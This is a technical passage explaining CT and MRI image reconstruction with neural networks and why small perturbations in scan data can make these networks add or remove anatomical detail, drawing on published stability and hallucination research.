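# False anatomical detail from neural image reconstruction under small input perturbations in medical imaging

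## How a scan becomes an image, and where a neural network enters

Image reconstruction turns a scanner's raw measurements into a picture of the body. In computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the raw measurements look nothing like anatomy, so a computer has to calculate the picture from them. For decades, computers did this with fixed formulas or with optimization methods built on simple assumptions about what images look like. Over roughly the past ten years, researchers have used neural networks for part or all of the calculation. These are functions with many adjustable numbers that a computer tunes on example images. They usually produce cleaner pictures from less data. With some networks, however, certain small changes to the measurements can add a vessel or a fold of brain that the patient does not have, or strengthen a faint pattern that was only noise.

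### What the scanner records

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many directions and measures how much each ray weakens. After a standard conversion, each reading is the total absorption of the tissue along one straight line. The readings, arranged by angle and position, form a sinogram. X-rays can harm the patient, so radiologists try to keep the dose low. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery* (Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to do this. The operator can turn down the X-ray tube, which makes every reading noisier, or record from fewer angles, which leaves gaps in the sinogram. *Benchmarking Learned Algorithms for Computed Tomography Image Reconstruction Tasks* (Kiss, Biguri and colleagues, 2024) also tests a third case, in which the scanner covers only part of the circle around the object.

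An MRI scan takes time because the scanner collects its readings bit by bit, and the patient must lie still throughout, since any movement spoils the result. Each reading gives the strength and position of one striped wave pattern with a certain spacing and direction, and adding up all the patterns gives the image. The full set of readings fills a grid called k-space. To save time, many scans skip much of k-space, which leaves too few readings to determine the image (Heckel, Jacob and colleagues, 2024, *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*). In an early and much-discussed stability test, the four MRI networks worked from between 15 and 60 per cent of a full set (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2019, *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*).

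The same equation describes both machines:

y = Ax + e

Here x is the true image as a list of pixel values, y is the list of readings, and e is noise and other error. The forward operator A describes the scanner mathematically. For CT, it is a table of numbers with one row for each ray. For MRI, it combines the sensitivities of the receiving coils, the conversion into wave patterns (a Fourier transform) and the choice of which patterns to keep. Reconstruction works backwards from y to x. If there are fewer readings than pixels, infinitely many images fit the readings exactly, even without noise.

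Suppose, for example, that an image has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, so that A is the single row (1, 1). An image with pixel values (3, 5) produces the reading 8, as do (4, 4), (5, 3) and (8, 0). Raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the reading. These changes, of the form (t, −t), make up the null space of A. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, describe objects in the null space as "invisible" to the imaging system. Every image is the sum of a part that the reading determines and a part in the null space, about which the reading carries no information. For the image (3, 5), these parts are (4, 4) and (−1, 1).

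Real scanners also have changes that are nearly invisible. If the toy scanner took a second reading, equal to one hundredth of the difference between the pixels, that reading would be 0.02 for this patient, and the two readings would in principle determine the image. But adding 0.02 of noise to the second reading would double the calculated difference, giving an image of (2, 6). Bhadra and colleagues group these weakly measured changes with the truly invisible ones in a "generalized" null space, because the data alone cannot determine either stably. To fill in that part of the image, a method needs prior information about what images look like, and methods differ mostly in where they get it.

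### The first image, and the network that corrects it

The simplest way to turn the readings into an image is to apply a fixed formula, which produces the initial reconstruction. In CT the usual formula is filtered back-projection. It sharpens each set of readings with a filter, then smears every value back across the image along the ray it came from. The smears combine into a picture of the anatomy if there are hundreds of angles, but leave streaks if there are only a few dozen. In MRI the usual formula fills the unmeasured places in k-space with zeros and converts the grid into an image. This zero-filled image has aliasing, in which parts of the anatomy reappear as ghost copies on top of other parts, or as a noise-like haze if the gaps are irregular. For the two-pixel scanner with one reading, the natural formula splits the sum evenly and returns (4, 4).

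Learned post-processing takes this flawed image and passes it through a network:

x̂ = N(By)

B is the fixed formula, N is the network, and x̂ is the final image. Auras, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems*, call this the simplest way to bring knowledge of the scanner into a learned method. Researchers train N on pairs of images, using good images from full scans as targets. To make the matching poor image, they simulate a low-dose scan or discard part of the k-space data, then apply B. Training adjusts the numbers inside N, over many passes through the collection, to minimize the total difference between N's outputs and the good images.

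The network is typically a U-Net, which Hauptmann and Cox (2020) explain in *Deep Learning in Photoacoustic Tomography*. Their paper is about images formed from light and sound, but the same mathematics applies here. A U-Net is built from convolutions, each of which replaces every pixel with a weighted combination of nearby pixels, using weights set by training, and is followed by a simple non-linear function. The network applies convolutions at full resolution, then shrinks the image by keeping the largest value in each two-by-two block. It repeats these steps, then enlarges the image in stages to its original size. At the coarse levels a single output can depend on a large part of the image, which the network needs to correct a streak that runs from one side to the other. Direct links carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Most designs add the network's output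 to the initial reconstruction, so the network is trained to produce a correction rather than a whole new image.

The formula N(By) includes no check of the correction against the scan. To check it afterwards, one can apply A to x̂ and see whether the result agrees with y to within the noise. This agreement is called data consistency, and Hauptmann and Cox note that plain post-processing cannot guarantee it. In the toy case, a network that receives (4, 4) might return (3, 5), which fits the reading, or (3, 6), which does not. Either way, the network guesses the difference between the pixels from its training images, because the reading contains no information about that difference, and such a guess must sometimes be wrong.

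### Three other ways to reconstruct

An unrolled network goes back to the measured data several times. Heckel and colleagues write one step of a common version as

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηₜ A\*(Axₜ − y) + Cₜ(xₜ)

The bracket is the mismatch between the data that the current image would produce and the data actually recorded. A\*, the adjoint of A, spreads that mismatch back over the pixels that contributed to it, ηₜ is a step size set in training, and Cₜ is a small network that removes noise and artefacts. The process stops after a fixed number of steps. Some of the best-performing MRI networks have this form. They can be smaller than a post-processing U-Net and need less training data, but they must apply A repeatedly. Auras and colleagues warn that running such a network for more steps than it had in training typically produces severe artefacts. In the two-pixel scanner, a mismatch in the sum moves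 both pixels up or down together, so the data step never changes their difference, however many times it runs, and only Cₜ can set it.

Fully learned networks map the readings straight to an image, x̂ = N(y), without the fixed formula. The best-known example is AUTOMAP, an MRI method whose first layers connect every reading to every pixel. Hauptmann and Cox calculate that one such layer would take about 500 gigabytes for a small three-dimensional scan with 64 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) along each side and 64 × 64 × 128 measurements. The trained network also works for only one arrangement of the detectors. Kiss and colleagues left fully learned methods out of their CT benchmark, citing their limited success.

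Total-variation (TV) minimization requires no training. Among all images that fit the data to within the noise level, it picks the one with the least total change between neighbouring pixels. For the reading 8, that is again (4, 4). On a real scan, TV favours flat regions with sharp borders, which suits many organs but can make fine texture look cartoonish. *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (Genzel, Macdonald and März, 2020) uses TV as a benchmark because it has a proven error bound. Under suitable conditions on the scanner and the image, its error is at most a constant times the size of the noise, whatever form the noise takes. Standard trained networks have no comparable guarantee.

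### Searching for the worst small change

Lacking a theorem, researchers look for counterexamples. Let R stand for any complete reconstruction method, so that R(y) is N(By) in the case of post-processing. The basic test looks for an adversarial perturbation, a small change δ to the readings that alters the image as much as possible:

maximize ‖R(y + δ) − R(y)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote a norm, which is a measure of size, and ε is the perturbation budget. Gandikota and colleagues limit the largest change to any single reading to 1, 2.5 or 5 per cent of the range of values in the clean data. Genzel and colleagues limit the overall length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They also measure damage as distance from the true image, while Gandikota and colleagues measure it from the reconstruction of the clean data. A value of ε is therefore hard to interpret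 without knowing the norm, and values from different papers are seldom directly comparable.

The search works much like training, except that it adjusts the input and keeps the network fixed. The computer starts from a small random δ. It works backwards through R to calculate, for every reading, whether a slight increase would push the output further away, then changes all the readings slightly in the directions that do. If δ exceeds the limit, the computer replaces it with the nearest perturbation within the limit. It then repeats the process. Gandikota and colleagues used 20 such steps in their main comparison. The distance the output moves has many local maxima, so Genzel and colleagues ran the search from several random starting points and kept the worst result.

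A search for the most damaging perturbation always gives a lower bound on the possible damage, because a longer or better search might find something worse. For the same reason, a failed search does not prove that a method is stable. Searches also give only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a method can magnify a difference between two inputs. Computing this constant exactly is infeasible even for moderately large networks, so Gandikota and colleagues report the largest magnification their searches found. One can also search for a perturbation that produces a chosen false detail, rather than the most damage.

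It matters whether a perturbation is added to the image or to the readings. Antun and colleagues looked for a small change r to the image, fed the readings A(x + r) to the network, and checked whether the output changed by far more than r. Such a perturbation represents a change in the patient, so a good method ought to show it at about its true size. Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, argued for perturbing the readings instead. Some errors in the readings match no change in any image. For example, if two detectors both record the sum of the two pixels and one reads slightly high, no patient could have produced that pair of readings. If the real scanner differs a little from the A in the software, the resulting error need not look like a change in anatomy either.

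Their most important reason concerns weakly measured detail. Suppose a scanner records the first pixel in full and the second at one hundredth of its strength, and a formula undoes this exactly by multiplying the second reading by 100. Changing the second pixel by 0.1 then changes the reconstruction by 0.1, but changing the second reading by 0.1 changes the reconstruction by 10. Antun and colleagues had observed that for many scanners every perturbation of the data corresponds to a change in the image. That is true here as well, but the corresponding image change has size 10, so a search among small image changes will never find it. A test that perturbs the readings is therefore stricter, and it also models noise more closely.

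Post-processing allows a perturbation to be added in a third place, between B and N, by altering the initial reconstruction directly. Huang and colleagues did this in an early CT experiment, and Genzel and colleagues object that the perturbation did not correspond to noise in the measurements. The objection is fair if the question is how a scanner will behave, because a change inserted after B may be one that no set of readings would have produced.

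Small perturbations can arise without an attacker. Antun and colleagues list causes including slight patient movement, faulty equipment and unavoidable physical noise, and they point out that a combination of these may be quite specific and hard to model in advance. They meant their test for researchers and for regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The worst case is also the traditional standard in numerical mathematics, where stability means a bound that holds for every small error. Random noise is a weak substitute for a worst-case test, because in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost never close to the worst one.

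Still, a worst case shows that a failure exists but not how often it will happen. Antun and colleagues acknowledged that large statistical tests might find such artefacts to be infrequent. There is some evidence that they may not be. In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) added ordinary random noise to a heart image and reconstructed it with one of the networks from the earlier test. They picked the worst of 100 noise samples by eye and found a false dark area. It appeared again when they repeated the experiment with 20 new samples, and with a single one. This was one network and one image, so it doesn't establish a failure rate, but it does show that random noise can cause the failure without a search for a harmful perturbation.

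*Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) distinguishes the effect of worst-case perturbations from two other possible problems, poor performance on scans unlike the training data and the loss of small but important features. A network can avoid one of these problems and still have another.

### What counts as a hallucination

A large change in the output may be obviously wrong, in which case a radiologist would discard the image and order a new scan. A false structure that looks real is more dangerous, and the field calls it a hallucination. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, distinguish hallucination, which is realistic but incorrect detail, from instability, which is heightened sensitivity to noise. The two often occur together, but a method that added the same false detail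 to every repeat of a scan would produce hallucinations without being unstable.

There is no agreed definition of hallucination. One of the more careful definitions, in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026), covers content that the reconstruction procedure has introduced or substantially amplified, that looks like meaningful structure rather than noise, and that is unfaithful to the true image in a way the measurements do not justify. It therefore includes faint patterns that a network has made stronger as well as wholly new ones. Blur, missing texture and small errors in pixel values do not count as hallucinations under this definition, because they make an image worse without adding anything to it.

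Ordinary artefacts fail a different condition, plausibility. Streaks around a metal implant are also false structures, but radiologists recognise them on sight and know their cause. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by FDA staff, defines hallucinations as plausible errors, which excludes such artefacts. It illustrates the distinction with two CT images. One has line artefacts that anyone can see, caused by the limited range of angles in the scan. The other is the output of a network given an image at a quarter of the normal resolution. It shows two loops of bowel where the patient has one continuous loop, along with a spot resembling plaque, and the mistake is evident only beside the full-resolution scan. The paper accepts that the threshold for plausibility varies with the task and the reader's training, and does not try to set one.

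Authors disagree about whether a missed finding counts as a hallucination, as when a network replaces a tumour with healthy-looking tissue. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "subtractive" hallucination, alongside the "additive" kind. *DREAM* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on nuclear medicine, recommends the narrow sense of the term and classes an omitted lesion as a general error. There are good reasons for both positions. The healthy-looking tissue is invented and as deceptive as an invented tumour, but plain blur and over-smoothing also hide lesions, so a term that covers every missed lesion would no longer describe a problem specific to networks. An added, realistic structure that the patient lacks is a hallucination on either view, and "removal" is a clear enough name for the other case.

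Bhadra and colleagues define a hallucination differently, as a false structure that comes from the method's prior assumptions and that the data could not have stably supported. By this definition, a classical method with a poor prior can also produce hallucinations. Even when the true image is available, subtracting it from the reconstruction does not isolate them, because the difference also contains errors from noise and from a faulty model of the scanner.

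### PSNR and SSIM

Most experiments in this field report two scores. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which one gets by squaring the error at every pixel, averaging, and taking the square root. With M for the largest possible pixel value, or the width of the range of values,

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(M / RMSE), and so RMSE = M · 10^(−PSNR/20)

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and higher is better. A PSNR of 40 dB means a typical error of 1 per cent of the range, 30 dB about 3.2 per cent, and 20 dB 10 per cent. Every 6 dB lost roughly doubles the error. On simulated low-dose chest CT without any perturbation, Gandikota and colleagues measured 30.4 dB for filtered back-projection and 35.5 dB after a post-processing U-Net, a drop in typical error from about 3.0 to 1.7 per cent of the range. They also compute PSNR on the readings, comparing Ax̂ with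 y, to measure data consistency.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and local pattern of two images window by window and averages the results. Identical images score 1. In the same experiment, the U-Net raised SSIM from 0.74 to 0.84.

Both scores average over the whole image, and a false detail is usually small. If a picture of 512 by 512 pixels is perfect except for one invented spot of 10 by 10 pixels that is too bright by a fifth of the range, its PSNR is about 48 dB. A faithful picture with an error of 1 per cent at every pixel, which few readers would notice, has a PSNR of 40 dB. The picture with the false lesion therefore scores about 8 dB better. Kc and colleagues report that PSNR, SSIM and RMSE over full images do not track whether learned methods preserve small, subtle features such as lesions and plaques, and Iagaru and colleagues criticise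 RMSE and SSIM for the same reason.

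## Why a network can draw anatomy that the data do not contain

A network's false details look like anatomy because the network learned what to add from images of anatomy. In the two-pixel scanner, a reading of 8 does not determine the difference between the pixels. Suppose nine in ten of the training patients with this reading had the image (3, 5) and one in ten had (5, 3). If training minimizes the average squared error, the network will return the mean of these images, (3.2, 4.8). If it minimizes the average absolute error, the network will return the median, (3, 5). Each answer minimizes its average error, but both are wrong for the patients with (5, 3), who get an image typical of the other nine in ten.

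A network uses the measured part of a real scan as context for filling in the rest. If a vessel enters a blurred region on one side and leaves it on the other, nearly all training images with similar surroundings had a vessel in between, so the network draws one. It is usually right, which is why learned methods score so well, but it has a lot to fill in. Gottschling and colleagues give the example of an MRI image of 256 by 256 pixels, for which the null space can have 49,152 dimensions out of 65,536. This happens when a scan keeps a quarter of k-space. Where training images with similar context disagree, the network tends to return a blurred average, which at least looks uncertain. Where they agree, it returns a sharp structure, which is just as sharp when the patient is an exception.

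### Separating what was measured from what was added

Bhadra and colleagues turned the distinction between measured and invisible parts into a calculation. They split every image as

x = x_meas + x_null, where x_meas = A⁺Ax and x_null = x − A⁺Ax

A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, which returns the image with the smallest norm among those that fit the data as well as possible. In a simplified MRI scanner with one coil, A⁺ is zero-filling. To find x_meas, the computer converts the image to k-space, sets the values that the scan skipped to zero, and converts the result back to an image. The removed values, converted back in the same way, give x_null.

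The researchers also move weakly measured components into x_null if the pseudoinverse would magnify their noise beyond a set limit. With a limit of 10, for instance, the toy scanner's weak second reading would not count as a measurement of the difference between the pixels.

Bhadra and colleagues then split the reconstruction x̂ in the same way and compare each part with a reference. The measured part should match A⁺y, the image that the data alone determine, so this comparison does not require the true image. The null-space part can only be compared with that of the true image, which is available only in simulations and for patients who also had a full scan. They call the two difference images hallucination maps.

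If the patient is (3, 5) and a network returns (3, 6), the total error is (0, 1). The measured part of the output is (4.5, 4.5) instead of (4, 4), so its error map is (0.5, 0.5). The null-space part is (−1.5, 1.5) instead of (−1, 1), so its error map is (−0.5, 0.5). The reading was 8 but the output adds up to 9, so a data-consistency step would change the output to (2.5, 5.5). This would remove the error in the measured part but leave the null-space error unchanged.

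To try out the maps, Bhadra and colleagues trained a post-processing U-Net on 2,500 adult brain images, using simulated scans that kept a third of k-space. They tested it on 69 other adult images and on 69 images of children from an epilepsy surgery study, which came from different MRI machines. They compared it with a TV method and the "deep image prior", which fits an untrained network to a single scan's data. That network had the same architecture as the U-Net, so any difference between the two reflects what the U-Net learned from its training images.

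The researchers smoothed each null-space map, kept the top 5 per cent of values and discarded small specks, which left the regions with large, coherent errors. In these regions, the median SSIM on the adult brains was 0.84 for the U-Net, 0.71 for TV and 0.73 for the deep image prior. On the children's brains, the figures were 0.75, 0.73 and 0.76, so training no longer gave the U-Net a clear advantage. One child's U-Net image also contained false structures that neither of the other methods produced, and the null-space map flagged them.

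The maps also separated errors that came from the data from errors that came from a method's assumptions. Bhadra and colleagues added a disturbance to the simulated data to imitate a scanner that differs from its mathematical description. In one adult image, this disturbance created a false structure in the output of all three methods. An ordinary error map showed the structure, but the null-space map did not, because the structure came from the data.

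However, a null-space map does not measure how realistic an error looks. TV smoothed away fine structures in the adult brains, and its maps showed more hallucination than those of the U-Net, which rendered the structures better. The definition excludes only pixels where the method added nothing, such as the output (4, 4) in the toy case. A large value can therefore mean an invented fold of brain, a missing one or blur, and Bhadra and colleagues left it to later work to tell these apart.

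### How a tiny change in the data switches a detail on

Why should a false structure appear when the data change only slightly? Gottschling and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final form in *SIAM Review* in 2025, give an argument that needs little more than the triangle inequality. Take two realistic images, x and x′ = x + x_det, which differ by a detail x_det such as a small vessel. Let R be any reconstruction method, and apply it to noiseless data from both. The two outputs can be closer together than the two true images only to the extent that the outputs are wrong:

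‖R(Ax′) − R(Ax)‖ ≥ ‖x_det‖ − ‖R(Ax′) − x′‖ − ‖R(Ax) − x‖

The data from the two patients differ by Ax_det. Dividing by the size of this difference gives a lower bound on the magnification, and so on the Lipschitz constant of R:

magnification ≥ (‖x_det‖ − both recovery errors) / ‖Ax_det‖

Suppose the detail has size 1, it changes the data by 0.01, and the network recovers each image with an error of at most 0.05. The outputs must then differ by at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.9, although the data differ by only 0.01. The network magnifies that change at least 90 times. (The published theorem uses a single number to bound both the recovery errors and the change in the data, but the step in its proof is the same.)

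The harmful perturbations follow from the bound. If the patient has no vessel and an error of exactly Ax_det enters the data, the network receives the data of a patient with the vessel and draws it to within 0.05, producing a false positive. If the patient has the vessel and the error is −Ax_det, the vessel disappears from the image, producing a false negative. In both cases, the network produces the image that would be correct for a patient whose error-free data matched its input.

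A data-consistency check would not catch either mistake, because the false image fits the disturbed data almost perfectly and would fit the undisturbed data to within about 0.01. Gottschling and colleagues therefore conclude that enforcing consistency does not remove the mechanism.

The derivation doesn't assume a neural network, so the same trade-off applies to every reconstruction method. If a method never magnifies a change in the measurements by more than a factor L, its errors on the two patients must add up to at least ‖x_det‖ − L‖Ax_det‖. With L = 10 in the example, the errors add up to at least 0.9, so at least one of them is 0.45 or more. If the detail lies entirely in the null space, they add up to at least 1 for any method.

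The guarantee that TV is both accurate and stable is consistent with this because it covers only images that meet certain conditions, and those conditions rule out pairs like x and x′. Suppose the error never exceeds C times the noise. Ax is noiseless data from x, so the output must equal x. The same data can also be read as data from x′ with noise of size 0.01, so the output must lie within 0.01C of x′. The two images therefore differ by at most 0.01C, which allows a detail of size 1 only if C is at least 100.

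Standard training has no such restriction. The loss penalizes errors in recovering x and x′, but it has no term for how close together their data lie. If the training set includes many such pairs, reducing the error on both images means increasing the magnification. According to the paper, a method that "overperforms" on two images can become unstable or hallucinate, and standard training may encourage this.

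### Why the harmful perturbations fill whole regions

Perturbations close to Ax_det can also produce the false vessel, which matters because no real error would ever match Ax_det exactly. Suppose the network recovers x′ to within 0.05 even when its data contain noise of size up to 0.003. Then every perturbation within 0.003 of Ax_det will make the network draw the vessel into the image of the patient who lacks it. These perturbations form a ball around Ax_det, and the better the network shows a real vessel despite noise, the larger the ball. The networks in use are continuous functions, so the ball always has a positive radius.

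The network also cannot tolerate noise of size up to 0.005 for both patients, so it must fail for at least one of them. Their noiseless data lie 0.01 apart, which puts a scan halfway between them 0.005 from each. If the network tolerated that much noise for both patients, it would have to reconstruct this scan as an image within 0.05 of both x and x′, which is impossible because x and x′ differ by 1.

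How often ordinary noise causes the failure depends on the noise component along Ax_det, the only component that helps to distinguish the two patients. Over a whole scan, random noise adds up to far more than 0.01, but nearly all of it is in directions unrelated to the vessel. For independent Gaussian noise, the component along Ax_det is typically as large as the noise in a single reading, however many readings there are. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the two patients are equally likely beforehand, even the best rule for choosing between them will be wrong about 31 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.0025, the error rate is about 2 per cent.

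The chance that a network reconstructs a detail correctly can therefore be close to even or nearly certain, depending on how strong the detail's trace in the data is compared with the noise. Gottschling and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, hallucinations and instabilities "are not rare events" if they occur at all. The false dark area that random noise produced in their heart image is an example. Their theorems assume a pair of realistic images that the scanner can barely distinguish, but do not establish how many such pairs exist for a given scanner and part of the body.

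### A stable method can still be wrong

The 90-fold magnification arose because the network recovered both images. Suppose instead that it recovers only x′, the image with the vessel, again with an error of 0.05. Suppose also that it is very stable, so that its output never changes by more than the data do. A scan of the patient without the vessel gives data that differ from those of x′ by 0.01, so the output lies within 0.06 of x′ and at least 0.94 from the true image. The reconstruction shows a vessel that this patient does not have, even though the data were not perturbed and the network is stable. Gottschling and colleagues call this detail transfer, and prove that accuracy on a single image is enough to cause it.

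In an even simpler version of the toy scanner example, the formula splits the reading evenly and the network always adds the correction (−1, 1). Patients (3, 5) and (5, 3) both get the image (3, 5), which fits the reading exactly but is wrong for the second patient. Raising the reading by 1 raises each pixel by a half, so the image changes by only about 0.71. An adversarial search would find no small change in the reading that alters the image much, and a data-consistency check would pass every image.

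Iagaru and colleagues give detail transfer a formal definition. It starts from a collection of realistic images and a noise level ε, which here is the largest error that the scanner itself may make. A method hallucinates the detail x_det on the patient x, at size η, if three conditions hold:

- The image with the detail, x + x_det, is realistic.
- For every noise sample in some chosen set, the output lies within η of x + x_det and at least η from x.
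- For at least one of these samples, the output is exactly x + x_det.

The last condition is easier to meet than it looks, because x_det can be the difference between an observed output and the truth. A method that produces several images from one scan meets the definition only if all of them lie close to the false image. The detail can also be the removal of a vessel or cyst, so the definition covers missed findings as well as invented ones.

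If the method is data-consistent, a hallucinated detail must be nearly invisible to the scanner. Both the true image and the false one fit the data y to within the noise level, so

‖Ax_det‖ ≤ ‖A(x + x_det) − y‖ + ‖y − Ax‖ ≤ 2ε

A consistent method, meaning one whose images match the measured data to within the noise level, cannot hallucinate a detail that would change the data by more than twice that level. Plain post-processing does not check its images against the data, so it can also draw details that are inconsistent with the data.

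Iagaru and colleagues also prove that, for details at least twice as large as η, a consistent method with realistic outputs transfers a detail to the patient x exactly when it is accurate enough on the image x + x_det, under a correspondingly shifted set of noise samples. Hallucinating the detail in one patient is thus equivalent to performing very well on another patient whose image contains it. Researchers can look for such hallucinations by studying the method's accuracy on the image with the detail, without knowing what the first patient really looks like.

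### How large a hidden detail can be

The unavoidable error depends on how much two patients can differ and still produce the same scan. Iagaru and colleagues call the set of all realistic images that could have produced the data y, given the allowed noise, the feasible set. Its diameter is the largest distance between any two images in it. Suppose both pixels in the toy scanner always lie between 2 and 6. For the reading 8, the feasible set stretches from (2, 6) to (6, 2), and its diameter is about 5.7. Every method must be wrong by at least half of that, about 2.8, for at least one of those two patients, because no single image can be closer than that to both. Splitting the sum evenly, which gives (4, 4), achieves this minimum.

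The main theorem applies this to hallucination. For any size η below half the diameter of the feasible set, a method that returns realistic images will hallucinate a detail of size η on some possible patient if it is too stable, meaning that its output stays within η of one fixed image under all the allowed noise. The same is true if the method is data-consistent and "concentrated", meaning that the images it produces from one scan all lie within η of each other. A network that returns only one image per scan is always concentrated.

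As in the toy case, the network outputs one realistic image, or a tight cluster of them, and some feasible patient's true image must differ from that output by at least half the diameter of the feasible set. For that patient, the difference is a realistic false detail. A consistent method with realistic outputs cannot hallucinate anything larger than the full diameter.

A method can avoid the theorem by returning a compromise that nobody would mistake for a real scan, or several clearly different images. Otherwise, the feasible set has to shrink, for example because the scanner takes more readings or produces less noise. The theorem applies to TV and to diffusion models, which build up an image from random noise in many steps, as long as their images count as realistic. It also applies to networks trained with added noise. As a worst-case result, the theorem guarantees that at least one possible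 patient is affected but does not establish how common such patients are.

Iagaru and colleagues trained three copies of a network to restore 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits from 12-by-12-pixel versions with no noise, moderate noise or strong noise. They left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. Without noise, no two digits had the same small image, so the data always determined the answer. The network trained without noise produced no false digits in the first 100 test images and accurately restored even the digits missing from its training set. Hallucinations increased with noise, and the network trained with the strongest noise turned a 4 into a 9. All three networks were trained without the same three digits, so that omission alone cannot explain the false digits. Noise made the small image compatible with both a 4 and a 9, so the feasible set contained both, but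 of those two digits the training set included only 9s.

### Vessels, ventricles and a missing cyst

For MRI, Iagaru and colleagues used a standard post-processing U-Net and more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI, a public collection of scans. They simulated scans eight times faster than normal, keeping the 22 central lines of k-space in full. They first looked for pairs of real slices whose scan data differed so little that the difference could be noise, but found none.

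This is limited evidence in the scanner's favour. A collection of 16,500 slices contains very few of the brains that could exist, and two people's brains differ in thousands of ways at once, most of them visible in the data. The dangerous pairs would be two versions of the same brain that differ in a single place.

The researchers therefore built such pairs by taking a detail from one brain image, removing the part that the scanner could measure, and blending the remainder into a second brain image. The blending changed the second image's data only slightly. If the result still looked like a real brain, it represented a possible patient whom the scan could not distinguish from the second one.

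In this way, they added blood vessels to one brain and removed them from another. In a third they replaced a central ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity, and in a fourth they added a pineal cyst, a small fluid-filled sac near the middle of the brain. All four modified brains looked realistic. When the U-Net received the data from each modified brain, it drew roughly the original brain, without the change. If a real patient had had the brain with the cyst, the network would have left the cyst out.

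A larger abnormality, labelled as a mass, gave a different result. Much of it was visible in the data, and removing that part changed the mass's appearance considerably. No data-consistent method could have invented the original mass from that scan. It was unclear whether the altered mass still looked realistic. If it did, the network's failure to show it would be a serious omission.

Iagaru and colleagues automatically swapped the central ventricle in 2,000 brain slices. They kept 1,686 pairs after excluding those with clearly different data, reconstructions that did not fit the data, or reconstructions that differed too much from each other. For each pair, they compared one U-Net output with both versions of the brain and recorded the larger of the two errors inside a box around the ventricle. This error can never be less than half the difference between the two versions, so finding that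 the bound held is not evidence of anything. More informatively, the network seldom came close to this minimum, although its errors were of the same order of magnitude. It did not return a midpoint between the two versions, and its output usually matched neither. Some errors were larger than the full difference, which is possible because two images are only a small sample of the feasible set.

These scans were simplified by merging the signals from several coils into one, and the realism of the pasted details was judged by eye. The experiment shows that a scan this fast can hide a cyst or a vessel, but not how often that happens in patients.

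Iagaru and colleagues also used the cyst to test stability. Treating the brain with the cyst as the true patient, they added ten different samples of mild random noise to its data and ran the U-Net on each. In the region of the cyst, every output differed from the network's first, cyst-free image by at most 0.0000133 per pixel on average. The true image differed from that first image by 0.00125, about 94 times as much. The outputs were nearly identical in this region and all left out the cyst, so repeating the scan with the same settings would not have revealed the mistake.

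## How learned post-processing strengthens patterns already in its input

The cyst in the last experiment left almost no trace in the scan data, so the network could only draw what its training made likely. Other false details start from a faint pattern in the initial reconstruction, such as a weak streak or a chance alignment of noise. A post-processing network learns to turn faint, damaged traces of anatomy into clean structure. If noise or a deliberate perturbation leaves a similar trace, the network can strengthen that too.

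### From the readings to the network's input

The usual formulas for the initial reconstruction are linear, so a perturbation passes through them separately from the patient's data:

B(y + δ) = By + Bδ

The unperturbed initial image is z = By, and the perturbation adds the pattern d = Bδ to it. In CT, raising a single reading adds a thin bright line along that ray, and the sharpening filter adds fainter dark lines beside it. Small errors in all the readings add up to fine texture and streaks. In MRI, changing one value in k-space adds faint stripes across the whole image. If δ is small, z + d usually looks like z with slightly more noise.

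The network then receives z + d, which resembles the inputs it was trained on. The networks in *LoDoPaB-CT, a benchmark dataset for low-dose computed tomography reconstruction*, for example, learned from images with streaks caused by noisy readings, and those in *A neural operator view on U-Nets for inverse imaging problems* (2026) learned from images with streaks caused by missing angles. In many such training pairs, artefacts partly hide a real structure, and the network learns to bring it out. The pairs also contain noise that happens to resemble structure, and the training loss penalizes the network for drawing it as structure. Training therefore balances the risk of missing real structures against the risk of drawing false ones.

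An adversarial search works backwards through both the network and filtered back-projection, so it can look for changes in the readings that back-projection turns into the patterns the network magnifies most. When Gandikota and colleagues attacked their CT U-Net this way, the largest magnification they found for the two stages together was about three times that for filtered back-projection alone.

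### The network's local derivative

For a small enough d, the network's response is almost linear:

N(z + d) ≈ N(z) + Jd

J is the network's local derivative, or Jacobian, a table with one row for each output pixel and one column for each input pixel. Each entry gives the change in one output pixel per unit change in one input pixel, so each row acts as a filter that combines input pixels into an output pixel. J depends on z, so these filters vary across an image and between patients. For larger d, J changes noticeably between z and z + d, and the approximation becomes poor.

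A singular value decomposition shows which patterns J magnifies. It consists of input patterns v₁, v₂, …, output patterns u₁, u₂, …, and gains s₁, s₂, …, which are never negative. If the perturbation is vₖ, the output changes by sₖuₖ. Each pattern has length 1, the input patterns are at right angles to each other, and so are the output patterns. Any perturbation is a mixture of input patterns, so

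Jd = s₁(v₁·d)u₁ + s₂(v₂·d)u₂ + …

The dot product vₖ·d measures how much of the pattern vₖ is in the perturbation d. It is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the two images. The network magnifies patterns with a gain above 1 and suppresses those with a gain below 1. The input and output patterns in a pair can look different. For example, vₖ might be a row of blurred fragments and uₖ a continuous line.

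Most post-processing U-Nets only add a correction to their input, so a pattern that doesn't affect the correction passes through with a gain of exactly 1. The correction must subtract noise to suppress it, and must add more of a faint vessel's pattern to strengthen the vessel.

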